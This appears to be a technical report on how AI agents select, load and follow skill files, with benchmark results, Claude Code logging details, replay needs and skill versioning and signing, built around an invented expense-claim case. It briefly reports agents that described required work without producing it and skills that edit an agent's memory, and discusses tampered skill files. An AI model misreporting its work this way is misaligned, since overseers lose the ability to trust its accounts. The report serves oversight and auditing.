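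In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, HASP averaged 51.0% accuracy on three sets of questions that require several web searches, compared with 31.2% for the same kind of agent without the programs and 20.5% for the model with written skills in its prompt. On mathematics the difference was much smaller, at 35.9% against 34.2% for the agent without programs. Larger models may follow written skills better than this one did, which would narrow the gap. HASP also suits only rules that a programmer can express as a condition, such as "reject receipts older than 60 days", and not rules like "be strict with untidy receipts". In a stronger version of HASP, a second model chooses among the programs that could apply. This raised accuracy on the search questions to 56.2%, but the choice again depends on a judgement that nobody can verify by reading code.

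### Deciding whether to use a skill at all

Most of these methods try to find the most relevant skill, but the agent may do better without one. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 513 pairs of runs on the same tasks, one with skills switched on and one without. Access to skills improved the result in 13.5% of pairs, made it worse in 8.4%, and had no clear effect in 78.2%. Some of the differences could be chance, since two runs of the same agent can differ anyway. The skills in the harmful cases resembled the task about as closely as those in the helpful ones, so a retriever's score can't be used to separate the two. A high score for expense-policy, for example, would not show that loading it would help.

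SelSkill trains the agent to make this decision. It finds points in a run where the model is uncertain what to write next and continues from each point twice, once with a forced call to the skill and once without. It marks the successful continuation as the preferred example, or the shorter one if both succeed, and discards the pair if both fail. The model learns from these pairs and from comparisons between whole successful and failed runs.

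On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 78.9% of tasks without skills and 75.8% with them. After three rounds of training, it succeeded in 86.7%, and its skill calls fell from 2.55 per task to 0.44. But on BFCL, a benchmark in which agents call functions over several turns, training led Qwen3-14B to call skills more often, and its score rose from 18.5% to 24.2%.

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, and the trace of a run doesn't record when the model skips a skill. An investigator therefore can't tell from the trace whether the model was right to leave the skill out or overlooked it.

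SkillDreamer, from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine Before Acting*, makes the decision more visible. It starts from the observation that tasks describe goals while skills describe procedures, so the right skill may not resemble the task. Before the agent starts, a language model lists up to five capabilities that the task will require and writes an imaginary skill for each. For the hotel claim, it might describe how to check a receipt against a submission deadline, which resembles expense-policy far more than the claim itself does. The first-stage score for a real skill combines both comparisons:

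score = 2 × similarity(task, real skill) + similarity(imaginary skill, real skill)

The system then reranks the candidates by the key terms they share with the task and takes the top skills for each capability in turn, until it has a set number. The agent never uses the imaginary skills, but they affect which real skills it sees, so a log of the selection is incomplete without them.

SkillDreamer has the agent assess, before each action, which capability it needs and whether one of the candidate skills provides it. If none does, the agent proceeds without a skill. A reminder after every five actions keeps the agent making these assessments in long runs. If the harness saves the assessments, they can show that the agent considered the expense-policy skill and declined it, but they are still the model's own account of its choice.

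Compared with ordinary embedding retrieval, SkillDreamer raised the share of completed tasks on the SkillUsage benchmark from 48.1% to 50.6% with GPT-5.5 and from 37.1% to 41.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These gains are modest, and the benchmark has only 84 valid tasks. The effect on loading was larger. With SkillDreamer's retrieval alone, DeepSeek opened at least one skill in 54.8% of runs, and adding the assessments raised that to 77.4%. However, loading more skills does not always help. On a second benchmark, SkillNet-Gym, GPT-5.5 completed 69.5% of tasks with no skills and 66.1% when the researchers gave it the skills that the benchmark lists as correct.

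## How often do agents load the right skill and follow it?

With a small library, agents open most of the skills that a task calls for. After researchers added 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents opened about a quarter of the relevant ones, and in half of all runs they opened no skill. Even the best agents carry out less than two thirds of what the right skill prescribes after opening it.

### Loading in a growing library

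Liu and colleagues measured skill loading on 82 tasks from SkillsBench. This benchmark supplies each task with files, an automatic check of the result, and the skills its creators consider relevant. Twenty-six of the tasks have one relevant skill, and the rest have two to seven. The researchers always installed the relevant skills and added 10, 100 or 1,000 others sampled at random from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted every task three times in each condition, under implicit routing.

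The main measure is loaded-skill recall, the share of the relevant skills that the agent opened during a run:

recall = relevant skills opened / relevant skills installed

If the hotel claim requires the expense-policy and receipt-reading skills, and the agent opens only expense-policy, recall is 50%. The zero-load rate is the share of runs in which the agent opened no skill.

| Irrelevant skills added | Recall | Zero-load rate | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
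|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Agents missed about a quarter of the relevant skills even when the library contained only relevant skills, although the prompt required them to check for a matching skill before running any command. Recall was lowest on tasks with several relevant skills. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills lowered recall from 91.9% to 38.0% on tasks with one relevant skill, and from 58.8% to 14.8% on tasks with four or more.

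Task success fell much less than recall. With 100 irrelevant skills, GLM-5's recall dropped from 79.6% to 55.0%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 57.3% to 56.1%. One reason is that the models could solve 26.8% to 34.1% of the tasks without skills. Another is that a task counts as solved if one of three runs succeeds. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, task success fell clearly, and MiniMax solved 29.3% of tasks, barely more than the 26.8% it solved with no skills.

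A smaller check on 37 tasks covered three proprietary models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64.9% of the tasks when the library held only relevant skills and 62.2% after the researchers added 1,000 irrelevant ones, a difference of one task. Its recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, which anyone monitoring only its solve rate would have missed. Recall also fell from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues treat these runs as a consistency check because the subset is small, but Claude's 50-point drop in recall is hard to attribute to chance.

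### Why agents leave relevant skills unopened

When the models only had to name the useful skills in the same library with 1,000 irrelevant skills, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones on average. GLM-5 picked 82.5%, but opened only 20.9% when it also had to do the task. Part of this gap may be harmless, because opening a skill takes a step that naming it doesn't, and an agent may reasonably decide that it can manage without the skill.

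The problem could come from the length of the list or from the content of the other entries. To find out which, Liu and colleagues took ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills and replaced every irrelevant name, description and file location with placeholders of about the same length. Recall rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, not far below the 73.5% agents reached on these tasks with no irrelevant skills. The list was about as long as before, so its length can't explain most of the loss.

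Masking one field at a time pointed to the descriptions:

| What the researchers masked in the irrelevant skills | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% |
| Names | 43.7% |
| Locations | 47.5% |
| Names and locations | 51.7% |
| Descriptions | 63.3% |

Masking both names and locations removed the identifiers an agent needs to open an irrelevant skill directly. The descriptions still reduced recall, so their effect seems to go beyond giving the agent wrong skills to open. Liu and colleagues suggest that each description acts as a small conditional instruction, roughly "use this when this situation arises", and that a thousand of these compete with the task for the model's attention. This is their interpretation of the agents' behaviour, and they did not measure anything inside the models.

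Another possible explanation is that removing the irrelevant descriptions makes the relevant skills very easy to spot, because they are the only ones in the list that still have a description. A better test might replace the irrelevant descriptions with readable text that offers the agent nothing to do. The single-field results also come from only one run per task and model, so small differences between them mean little.

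Telling the agent to consider skills before starting helped only partly. On the same ten tasks, this instruction cut the zero-load rate from 62.2% to 15.7% and raised recall to 44.6%. But the agents' opening plans included only 39.9% of the relevant skills, compared with 70.6% when the same models only had to choose skills. The cruise-control and D3 runs described earlier both come from this condition. A company that adds such a reminder to its system prompt can expect its agents to open skills more often but still miss about half of the ones they need.

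### From loading to following

Han and colleagues designed Skill-Use to measure loading and following separately. The benchmark has 79 real skills and 177 tasks, and the researchers ran eight models on it in both Claude Code and Codex. They score each run on three measures:

- Trigger (g) is 1 if the agent retrieved the target skill and 0 if it didn't.
- Compliance (C) is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed steps that the agent carried out.
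- Boundary (B) is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the agent respected.

The overall Skill-Use score combines them:

SU = g × [0.7C + 0.3B]

Suppose expense-policy prescribes four steps. Calculating the receipt's age with a script has a weight of 1, and three minor steps have a weight of 0.5 each. If the agent runs the script and completes one minor step, C is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. The skill also contains three prohibitions with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.75. If the agent breaks one with a weight of 0.75, B is 1.75 / 2.5 = 0.7. The score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63 if the agent opened expense-policy. If it took the same actions without opening the skill, the score is 0.

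The table gives the averages for four of the eight models.

| Model | Harness | Trigger | Compliance in runs that opened the skill | SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 0.972 | 0.625 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0.966 | 0.490 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 0.940 | 0.638 | 0.597 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex | 0.881 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 0.324 | 0.638 | 0.267 |
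| GLM-5.1 | Codex | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Claude Code | 0.446 | 0.590 | 0.318 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Codex | 0.684 | 0.304 | 0.238 |

GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the best overall score, 0.613. It opened the target skill almost every time but left out more than a third of the prescribed work, by weight. GLM-5.1 followed skills as well as any model in the study, but in Claude Code it opened the target skill in only about a third of runs. A company using GLM-5.1 would need to get the skill into the context another way, for example by choosing it in advance. Doing this for GPT-5.5 would gain almost nothing.

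The same model also behaved differently in the two harnesses. GLM-5.1 opened the target skill more than twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 opened it about as often in both but followed it much less closely in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in Codex. The comparison is imperfect because runs could take 120 turns in Claude Code but only 80 in Codex, which may have cut some longer Codex runs short. Even so, a company can't assume that a model tested in one harness will use skills equally well in another.

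When Han and colleagues put the whole skill into the agent's initial instructions in Codex, Trigger rose, most of all for the models that rarely opened skills by themselves. But scores barely differed in runs where the agent engaged the skill both with and without preloading, so preloading didn't solve the problem of getting agents to follow skills. Agents complied best with skills for file processing, databases and data science, which tend to name a tool or a file format. They did worse with skills for business analysis and software architecture, which require open-ended planning.

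### How much of this is really following?

Some compliance occurs without any reading. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1's average compliance was 0.455 over all runs and 0.638 over the 32.4% in which it opened the skill. If both averages cover the same set of runs, its compliance in the runs where it never opened the skill was about 0.37:

(0.455 − 0.324 × 0.638) / 0.676 ≈ 0.37

So the agent met over a third of the requirements, by weight, without having seen them, even though Han and colleagues had already screened out generic ones. Respecting a prohibition is even weaker evidence that an agent read the skill. GLM-5.1 respected 0.639 of the prohibitions over all runs and 0.632 in the runs where it had opened the skill, so there is no sign that reading them made it more likely to respect them.

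Scoring adds some uncertainty. The researchers used fixed checks where they could, such as whether a file contains a certain value, and had GPT-5.4 judge the remaining items. When five human annotators marked 100 sampled items, pairs of them agreed on 86. Scoring 83 of the runs three times each gave a typical spread of 0.12 for Compliance and 0.14 for the combined score. That spread matters little in an average over 177 tasks, but a single run scored at 0.63 could easily have scored 0.5. Some Claude Code scores also differ between the paper's tables. GLM-5.1 has an SU of 0.267 in the main results and 0.202 in an appendix with the same weights, and the lower figure fits its trigger rate better.

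The compliance figures may not apply to ordinary skills. Han and colleagues chose documents with many strict and unusual rules, because following such rules leaves traces that a scorer can check. An ordinary skill has fewer of these rules, so an agent would probably follow more of it.

Following a skill closely is also not always good. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) tested agents on skills with faults, such as documentation that describes a function missing from the code. The three models encountered the faults about equally often, but following them led to failure in 30% of Haiku's runs, 24% of Qwen's and 12% of DeepSeek's. Missing functions accounted for 41 of these 97 failures. Agents often noticed contradictions and worked around them.

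An agent can also make mistakes by applying a sound skill in the wrong situation. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases with skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically, missed a condition, or carried over an assumption that no longer held. For example, if expense-policy has an exception for employees on sick leave, an agent could run the date script exactly as instructed but overlook the exception and reject a valid claim.

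### Missing skills and wrong skills

In both studies, agents failed to open a skill far more often than they opened a wrong one. Han and colleagues installed 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills in Claude Code, always including the target skill and choosing the others at random. Performance dropped between 1 and 10 skills and then changed little, and wrong choices stayed at a few percent. In the larger study by Liu and colleagues, adding the first 10 irrelevant skills lowered recall by only 5 percentage points, but recall fell another 15 points by 100 and 26 more by 1,000. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so their results don't form a single curve. Even so, a company can't assume that agents that work well with 30 skills will also work well with 300.

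Liu and colleagues found that even with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, agents opened a skill from outside the relevant set in only 7.2% of runs. In about half of those runs, the agent opened a close substitute for a relevant skill it missed, such as pdf-reader for pdf. A substitute may work just as well, so recall slightly understates how often agents got the instructions they needed. When agents opened any skills in the largest library, 76% to 89% of those skills were relevant, depending on the model. An investigator who finds a skill in the trace can therefore expect that it was usually a sensible choice, but can infer much less from finding none, because agents often skip skills they need.

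Testing agents with randomly sampled distractor skills probably makes wrong choices look rarer than they are in practice. Most skills drawn from a marketplace have nothing to do with the task, so an agent would mistake few of them for the right one. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) added lookalikes, for example pairing a skill that adds up numbers with one that computes their average. With 20 clearly distinct skills, the model picked the right one every time. With one or two lookalikes per skill, accuracy fell even when the library was no larger. *SkillCoach* (2026), which scores whether agents select the right skill and follow its key steps separately from the final answer, reports that overlapping skills and near misses are normal in company libraries. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a study with random distractors about how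 often an agent would confuse the German and Austrian expense policies.

Agents also open skills that they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks whose topic resembled a skill but whose output didn't call for it, such as a request for a release note in a software project. The models that scored best on ordinary tasks tended to open the unneeded skill more often. The six models tested differed on nine of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the unnecessary calls on those nine.

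*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) may soon provide better evidence on lookalikes. It is a published plan for 20,400 trials with two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in four harnesses. The libraries will hold between 1 and 140 skills, and some will consist entirely of near-duplicates. The researchers will repeat most conditions ten times with identical inputs, which should show how often an agent opens a skill in one run and ignores it in the next. With only ten repetitions, however, the difference between two such conditions will be statistically significant only if their invocation rates are at least 40 percentage points apart.

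### What a correct result or a loaded skill can prove

A correct result is poor evidence that the agent loaded the intended skill. *mimeo* (2026) turned public material by well-known computer scientists into skills and installed them for 16 runs on tasks with answer keys. The agents opened the skill in only 5 of the runs. Average coverage of the expected points was 0.979, compared with 0.957 when the same material was in the context throughout. The five runs could not have been identified from the answers alone.

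Test results labeled "with skills" can also include runs in which the agent read no skill. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose which installed skills to read and counts runs in which an agent read none as ordinary attempts. That is a sensible way to measure the effect of installing a library. But if the expense company ran such a test, a good average wouldn't show that the agent had read expense-policy before any particular rejection.

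Decisions that depend on several skills are the hardest to vouch for. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent needs four skills and has a 0.6 probability of opening each, independently of the others, it opens all four in about 13% of runs. In the ten-task experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents with 1,000 irrelevant skills opened every relevant skill in 6.7% of runs. For the hotel claim, a record that the agent opened receipt-reading would therefore be little evidence of whether it had also opened expense-policy.

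A record that the agent opened expense-policy would not show that it followed the skill. Han and colleagues call a run a "sham trigger" if the agent opens the skill but then scores below 0.3 on Compliance. A log of skill calls would not distinguish such a run from one in which the agent followed every step. To find out whether the agent followed the 60-day rule, the company has to check that rule against what the agent did, such as which dates it passed to the script and what the script returned.

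The agent's own account can't replace that check. While developing their scoring rules, Han and colleagues found that their judges had given credit to models that described the required behaviour but never wrote the output. They then showed the judge only the finished file whenever a requirement concerned the output. Their text-matching checks also sometimes matched a filename that the model had only mentioned, so they restricted these checks to the recorded tool calls.

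## What do logs of skill use record, and what do they miss?

Logs can record that an agent invoked a skill, when it did so, and what triggered the call. With more settings enabled, they can also save the text the agent read and the actions it took. Logs don't record whether the skill changed the decision, and a skill can influence a decision even if the log contains no invocation.

### The skill_activated event in Claude Code

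Claude Code exports its logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records from software to a monitoring system. The export is off until a company configures it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then logs an event called `skill_activated` whenever the agent calls a skill through the Skill tool or a user starts one with a slash command. Besides the time and the IDs of the session and the prompt, the event has three main fields:

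- `skill.name` contains the skill's name or a placeholder.
- `invocation_trigger` is `user-slash` if a user typed the command, `claude-proactive` if the agent made the call, and `nested-skill` if the call came from another skill.
- `skill.source` gives the kind of place the skill came from, such as the user's settings, the project's settings or a plugin (an installable bundle of extensions).

Anthropic doesn't define the boundary between the last two triggers, so it isn't clear which value Claude Code would log if the agent opened fraud-check because of an instruction in expense-policy. None of the three fields identifies the skill's version.

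By default, the event shows the placeholder `custom_skill` for any skill that a user wrote or that came from a third-party plugin. The expense company wrote its three skills itself, so all three would appear as `custom_skill`. To see the real names, the company has to turn on detailed logging by setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`.

### The skill label on model requests

Claude Code also records which skill was active during each request to the model, in a label called `skill.name`. The label is absent if no skill was active. Anthropic suggests using it to work out how much each skill costs.

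The label is good for that purpose but is weak evidence that the skill influenced a decision. Calling the skill sets the label, whatever the model then does with the instructions. If the agent rejects the hotel claim and then drafts a letter about it with expense-policy still active, the request for the letter also carries the label. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify when a skill stops being active, or which name the label shows after the agent has called two skills.

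Subagents inherit the label. If the expense agent started a subagent to convert a bill from forints to euros, the subagent's requests would carry the label expense-policy, even though its own context window may never have contained that skill's text.

The default rules for hiding names also differ between the event and the label:

| Where the skill came from | Name in `skill_activated` | Name on model requests |
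|---|---|---|
| Built into Claude Code | Real name | Real name |
| Plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace | Real name | Real name |
| Written by the user or company | `custom_skill` | Real name |
| Third-party plugin | `custom_skill` | `third-party` |

A company that searches its `skill_activated` events for expense-policy may therefore find nothing, even though the name appears on hundreds of model requests. Detailed logging shows the real names in both places, but before version 2.1.273 it didn't show them in request labels.

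### A log of the hotel claim

The following log is invented and simplified, but it uses Claude Code's event types. Detailed logging is on. The agent handles the claim on 10 September 2026, and the receipt is from 2 July, so it is 70 days old.

| Line | Time | Event | Main details | Facts it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | `user_prompt` | 412 characters, text hidden | None |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | `api_request` | No skill active, 21,300 input tokens | None |
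| 3 | 09:14:05 | `skill_activated` | expense-policy, `claude-proactive`, `projectSettings` | Available, selected |
| 4 | 09:14:06 | `tool_result` | Skill tool, expense-policy, success | Loaded |
| 5 | 09:14:09 | `api_request` | expense-policy active, 24,900 input tokens | Loaded |
| 6 | 09:14:10 | `tool_result` | Bash tool, `python receipt_age.py 2026-07-02 2026-09-10`, success | Followed, in part |
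| 7 | 09:14:13 | `api_request` | expense-policy active, 25,100 input tokens | Loaded, if the text was still in the context |
| 8 | 09:14:14 | `tool_result` | Claims tool, status "rejected", reason "receipt over 60 days old" | Followed, in part |

Line 3 shows that the agent could use expense-policy and chose it without a command from the user, but it contains no information about receipt-reading or fraud-check. At the start of a session, Claude Code logs each enabled plugin and the number of skill folders it declares. These entries don't include the skills' names or cover skills installed outside plugins.

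Lines 4 and 5 are good evidence that a skill loaded. The Skill tool succeeded, and the next request was 3,600 tokens longer, which fits a skill's instructions entering the context. Neither line contains the instructions. Claude Code has a setting that adds tool output to its traces, but only for certain tools, such as file reads and shell commands, and not for the Skill tool.

Line 6 shows the agent calculating the receipt's age with a script, as expense-policy prescribes. The log includes the two dates but not the script's result, which an investigator can easily recalculate. The rejection in line 8 matches both the skill's 60-day rule and the staff handbook, so it doesn't show which text the agent relied on. No line supports the fifth fact, that the skill made a difference.

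With default settings, the company's log would contain much less detail. Line 3 would show only `custom_skill`, line 6 would show only that a shell command had succeeded, and line 8 would show only that an external tool had succeeded. Lines 5 and 7 would still be labeled expense-policy, but nothing would indicate that the agent had followed it.

Events can also go missing. The company might have built its agent with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit that runs Claude Code inside other software. Anthropic warns in its SDK guide that, by default, the agent keeps running without any visible error if the monitoring system is unreachable. Claude Code sends events in batches every five seconds, and any unsent events are lost if the process is killed. Each event has a sequence number, so a gap in the numbers may reveal a loss in the middle of a run, but not one at the end. The SDK attaches the identity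 of the company's account to each event, so the company has to add the employee's identity itself to find all decisions about one person.

### What full request bodies add

Claude Code can also log the full body of each request to the model. A body contains the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, including the results of tool calls. The body for line 7 would contain the list of skills that the agent could see, the text of expense-policy, the handbook and the output of the date script. It would directly prove that the skill was available and loaded, and that its text was still in the context just before the rejection. It would also confirm that the context included the handbook's identical limit, which is why the fifth fact is doubtful in this case.

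The company can have Claude Code put the bodies in the event log or save them as separate files. In the log, Claude Code cuts each body off at 60 KB by default. One skill of the recommended maximum length takes up about a third of that, so a long session would soon exceed the limit. The separate files contain the full bodies. Since version 2.1.274, an ID links each response to the request that produced it.

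Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking, the reasoning it writes before it answers, from these bodies, and no setting changes this. If the agent had compared the skill with the handbook in its thinking, that passage would be missing, though it would only have been the model's own account.

Request bodies can also contain everything sensitive in a claim, so many companies will leave logging of them off. Claude Code stores session transcripts locally, but by default it deletes them after 30 days. If an employee contests the rejection two months later, only the exported events may remain.

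### How other harnesses and the common standard compare

GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can also record the names of invoked skills. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists a `skill_name` field on the record of a tool call. File paths and shell commands appear only if content capture is on. Since July 2026, administrators have been able to decide for their whole organisation whether Copilot captures prompts, responses and tool content, and whether developers may change that setting (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI*, 2026). But one setting may not cover every agent in the editor. skills.sh's *OpenTelemetry in VS Code*, a registry copy of Microsoft's instructions, describes separate logging systems for Copilot Chat and for the Copilot, Claude and Codex agents that VS Code hosts.

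Codex provides some evidence of whether skills were available. In April 2026, OpenAI's *codex-otel* added a warning for when Codex trims its skill list. Codex now also records how many skills were enabled at the start of a conversation and how many stayed on the list. If the expense company had 400 skills, these counts might show that 90 were missing from the list, but not whether fraud-check was one of them. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry*, warns that Codex exports tool results even when prompt logging is off, and that these can include file contents. That is a privacy risk, but it could also preserve the text of a skill that the agent opened as a file.

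Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents has separate tools for loading a skill's instructions, reading one of its other files and running one of its scripts. A log of these calls would show how much of a skill the agent used, which a single `skill_activated` event doesn't. But Cloudflare's *Agent Skills* doesn't describe a log event for any of these calls, so developers should check that their own logs capture them. The toolkit does log a warning if it skips a skill because another has the same name.

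Even products from the same company can log skills differently. Anthropic lists six types of event for Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app, and none is specifically for skills. A skill call may still appear among the tool results, but current versions leave out the arguments of tool calls unless an administrator chooses to include them.

A common standard would make these logs easier to compare. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming log fields. The older list in its *Gen AI* has fields for agents, tools, prompts, workflows and retrieved documents, but none for skills. Its nine standard operations include running a tool and invoking an agent, but not loading a skill. OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to a new repository, which Ecosyste.ms dates to 5 May 2026, so the current version may have a field for skills. An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic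 Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still marked the rules for recording agents as in development, so they may change.

Developers can use the general fields in the meantime. The arguments of a tool call can contain the skill's name, and the field for system instructions can contain the skill list. The field for retrieved documents suits the shortlist from an explicit routing step, because it requires an ID and a relevance score for each document. However, apps record messages and instructions only when someone configures them to, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*.

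### How a skill can influence a decision without an invocation

Even a complete log of invocations would miss some of a skill's influence. Most simply, a skill's description can affect the agent even if nobody calls the skill, as the masking experiment by Liu and colleagues showed. The descriptions would appear in a request body but not in `skill_activated` events.

The agent may also have loaded the skill earlier in the session. Suppose it handles twenty claims in one session and opens expense-policy for the first. The text stays in the conversation, so the agent doesn't need to open the skill again. Anthropic recommends filtering events by prompt ID to find everything a prompt triggered. For the twentieth claim, that filter would return no `skill_activated` event, even though the skill's full text was in the context, so an investigator has to search the whole session.

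In a longer session, Claude Code may replace the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary could keep the rule "reject receipts over 60 days old" without the name of the skill it came from. The log event for each compaction records the time and the approximate number of tokens before and after, but not the summary. Anthropic documents compaction but not how often summaries keep a skill's rules. Logged request bodies would show whether this summary kept the rule.

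An agent can also open SKILL.md like any other file. Anthropic's definition of `skill_activated` covers only the Skill tool and slash commands, so an ordinary file read probably doesn't trigger the event. The log would instead contain a file read or a shell command, and would show the path only if detailed logging was on. The same applies if the agent runs a skill's script directly. Investigators should therefore search the events for the skill's name and the logged paths and commands for its folder.

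Earlier runs can influence a decision. In one of them, the agent may have followed a skill that told it to change MEMORY.md, like the one Nian and colleagues reported. It may also have edited the graph of skills in SkillDAG. Similarly, the expense agent might copy the old 60-day limit from expense-policy into a notes file in August and apply it in September. The September log might show that the agent read the notes, but not that the limit came from expense-policy.

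Finally, a model can learn a skill's content during training. In context distillation, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021, developers train a model to answer as if a certain text were in its prompt, even when it isn't. If the expense company trained its own model this way on expense-policy, the model might keep applying the 60-day limit after someone had corrected the skill. SelSkill provides weaker evidence. Its training made Qwen3-8B call skills far less often on ALFWorld but succeed more often. The model may have absorbed what the skills taught, or just learned when it didn't need them. The log of a single run doesn't record what a model learned in training, so an investigator would need the training records.

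### What a replay needs

A replay runs the agent again from a saved state, for example with expense-policy removed, to see whether it still rejects the claim. Logged request bodies are the best starting point, but they lack the model's extended thinking. A replay that starts midway through a run may therefore give the model less text than it had originally. To make a replay of the hotel decision possible, the company would have to save the following:

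- **Every request and response in full.** These should include the requests of any subagents and the summaries that replaced older messages.
- **The exact model version and its settings.** Even with these, the same request can produce different answers. Some models accept a seed, a number that makes identical results more likely.
- **The whole skill library as it was at the time.** This includes scripts, reference files and skills the agent never opened, because it may open a different one in the replay.
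- **The other files the agent could read.** The handbook and any notes from earlier runs could contain the same rule as the skill.
- **The input and output of every tool call.** The claims database will have changed since September, so the replay needs the answers it gave then.
- **The date the agent was working with.** If the replay takes place in December and the agent uses the current date, the receipt will be too old even under the correct 90-day limit.
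- **The harness version and its configuration.** This includes hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at set points and that can add text to the context. Claude Code's hook events record how many characters the hooks added, but not the text.
- **Any human approvals or corrections during the run.** Without them, the replay may stop or take a different path at the point where someone stepped in.
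- **The original decision and the reason given for it.** These are what the company will compare the replay with.

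## Can a record show which version of a skill ran and who wrote it?

A record can show exactly which text an agent loaded if it includes a hash of that text, computed when the agent loaded it, and someone has kept a copy with the same hash. The record can rarely prove who wrote the text. Author fields are optional, and anyone can fill them in. A signature identifies only the signer, who may have copied the skill.

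### Why a name doesn't identify a skill's contents

In a different version of the expense case, the expense-policy skill had the correct 90-day limit until 08:50 on 10 September, when someone in IT changed it to 60. At 09:14 the agent opened the skill and rejected the 70-day-old receipt. Half an hour earlier it would have read the correct limit, but the log would contain the same skill name either way, because Claude Code's `skill_activated` event has no version field.

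Two skills can also share a name. Cloudflare's toolkit lets developers combine skills from several sources, such as a folder shipped with the agent and a cloud storage bucket. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the toolkit keeps the first skill registered under a name and skips later duplicates. If the folder and the bucket each hold a skill named expense-policy, one with a 90-day limit and the other with a 60-day limit, the agent reads the limit from whichever source the developer listed first. The toolkit also skips any source that fails to load. If the folder was listed first but failed, the agent would presumably get the bucket's copy, and the only sign would be a warning in the log. *Skilldex* (2026), a package manager for skills, instead searches three levels (project, shared and global) and uses the most local copy.

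The same command can install different versions of a skill on different days. If the user doesn't specify a version, GitHub's *gh skill install* fetches the latest release, or the current state of the repository's main branch if there are no releases. Some agent systems also rewrite their own libraries. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes one that generates skills from scientific resources, then repeatedly tests and repairs them. Its registry marks each entry as untested, repaired or verified. A repair may change a skill's text without any human editing it.

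### Version numbers, hashes and signatures

A content hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a 90 to a 60 in the file gives a completely different code. The signer creates a signature with a private key that only they should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

| Record | After the change to 60 days | What it establishes | What it doesn't establish |
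|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Still 1.2, unless the editor changes it | What the publisher called this release | That all copies of 1.2 are the same, or that anyone reviewed them |
| Content hash | Different | Whether the text is identical to a saved copy | Who changed it, or whether the limit is right |
| Signature | Invalid, unless someone signs the new text | That the holder of a certain key signed exactly this text | Who wrote it, or whether an agent loaded it |

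In the Agent Skills format, version and author are optional metadata that the publisher types in. All 163 skills in the library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) have a version number, but four have no author. The paper warns that version numbers don't measure how thoroughly anyone reviewed a skill.

A hash can't be turned back into text, so the company also has to keep every version of the skill. The hash should cover the whole folder, since an edit to the date script could change the decision without touching SKILL.md. It also has to match the version that entered the agent's context. If the agent had opened expense-policy at 08:30 and handled the claim later in the same session, it would have used the 90-day text even though the file on disk had already been changed to 60 days.

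Existing tools cover only part of this. When GitHub's command installs a skill, it writes the source repository, the version and a hash of the source folder into SKILL.md, so this information travels with the skill wherever someone copies it (GitHub, 2026). But *gh skill update* looks for changes by comparing that stored hash with the repository. If IT edited the installed copy, the stored hash would still be the one for the 90-day version, and the check would miss the edit. An investigator would have to compute a new hash of the installed copy and compare it with the hash of a fresh install of the same version. Even an unedited copy wouldn't match the publisher's folder, because installation adds lines to SKILL.md.

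*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lockfile, a list with the SHA-256 hash of each approved skill version. The installer compares each skill's hash with the list and treats any mismatch as tampering or a corrupted lockfile. Fixing a typo without changing the version number would also cause a mismatch. More importantly, a check at installation can't catch an edit made months later, like the one at 08:50.

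Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, advises companies to log every addition, change and removal of a skill with its hash, source and approver. In the expense case, such an entry would show that the skill's text changed 24 minutes before the agent opened it, and who approved the change. But if the IT employee edited the file directly and bypassed the log, there would be no entry.

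### SIGIL: checking the skill when the agent loads it

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose a system that makes this check part of loading. SIGIL works in three stages:

1. **Submission.** A developer submits a skill, and at least five auditors examine it independently, each with a method of their choice. Auditors with a better record have more weight. In the suggested setup, the skill passes if "safe" votes make up at least 60% of the weight.
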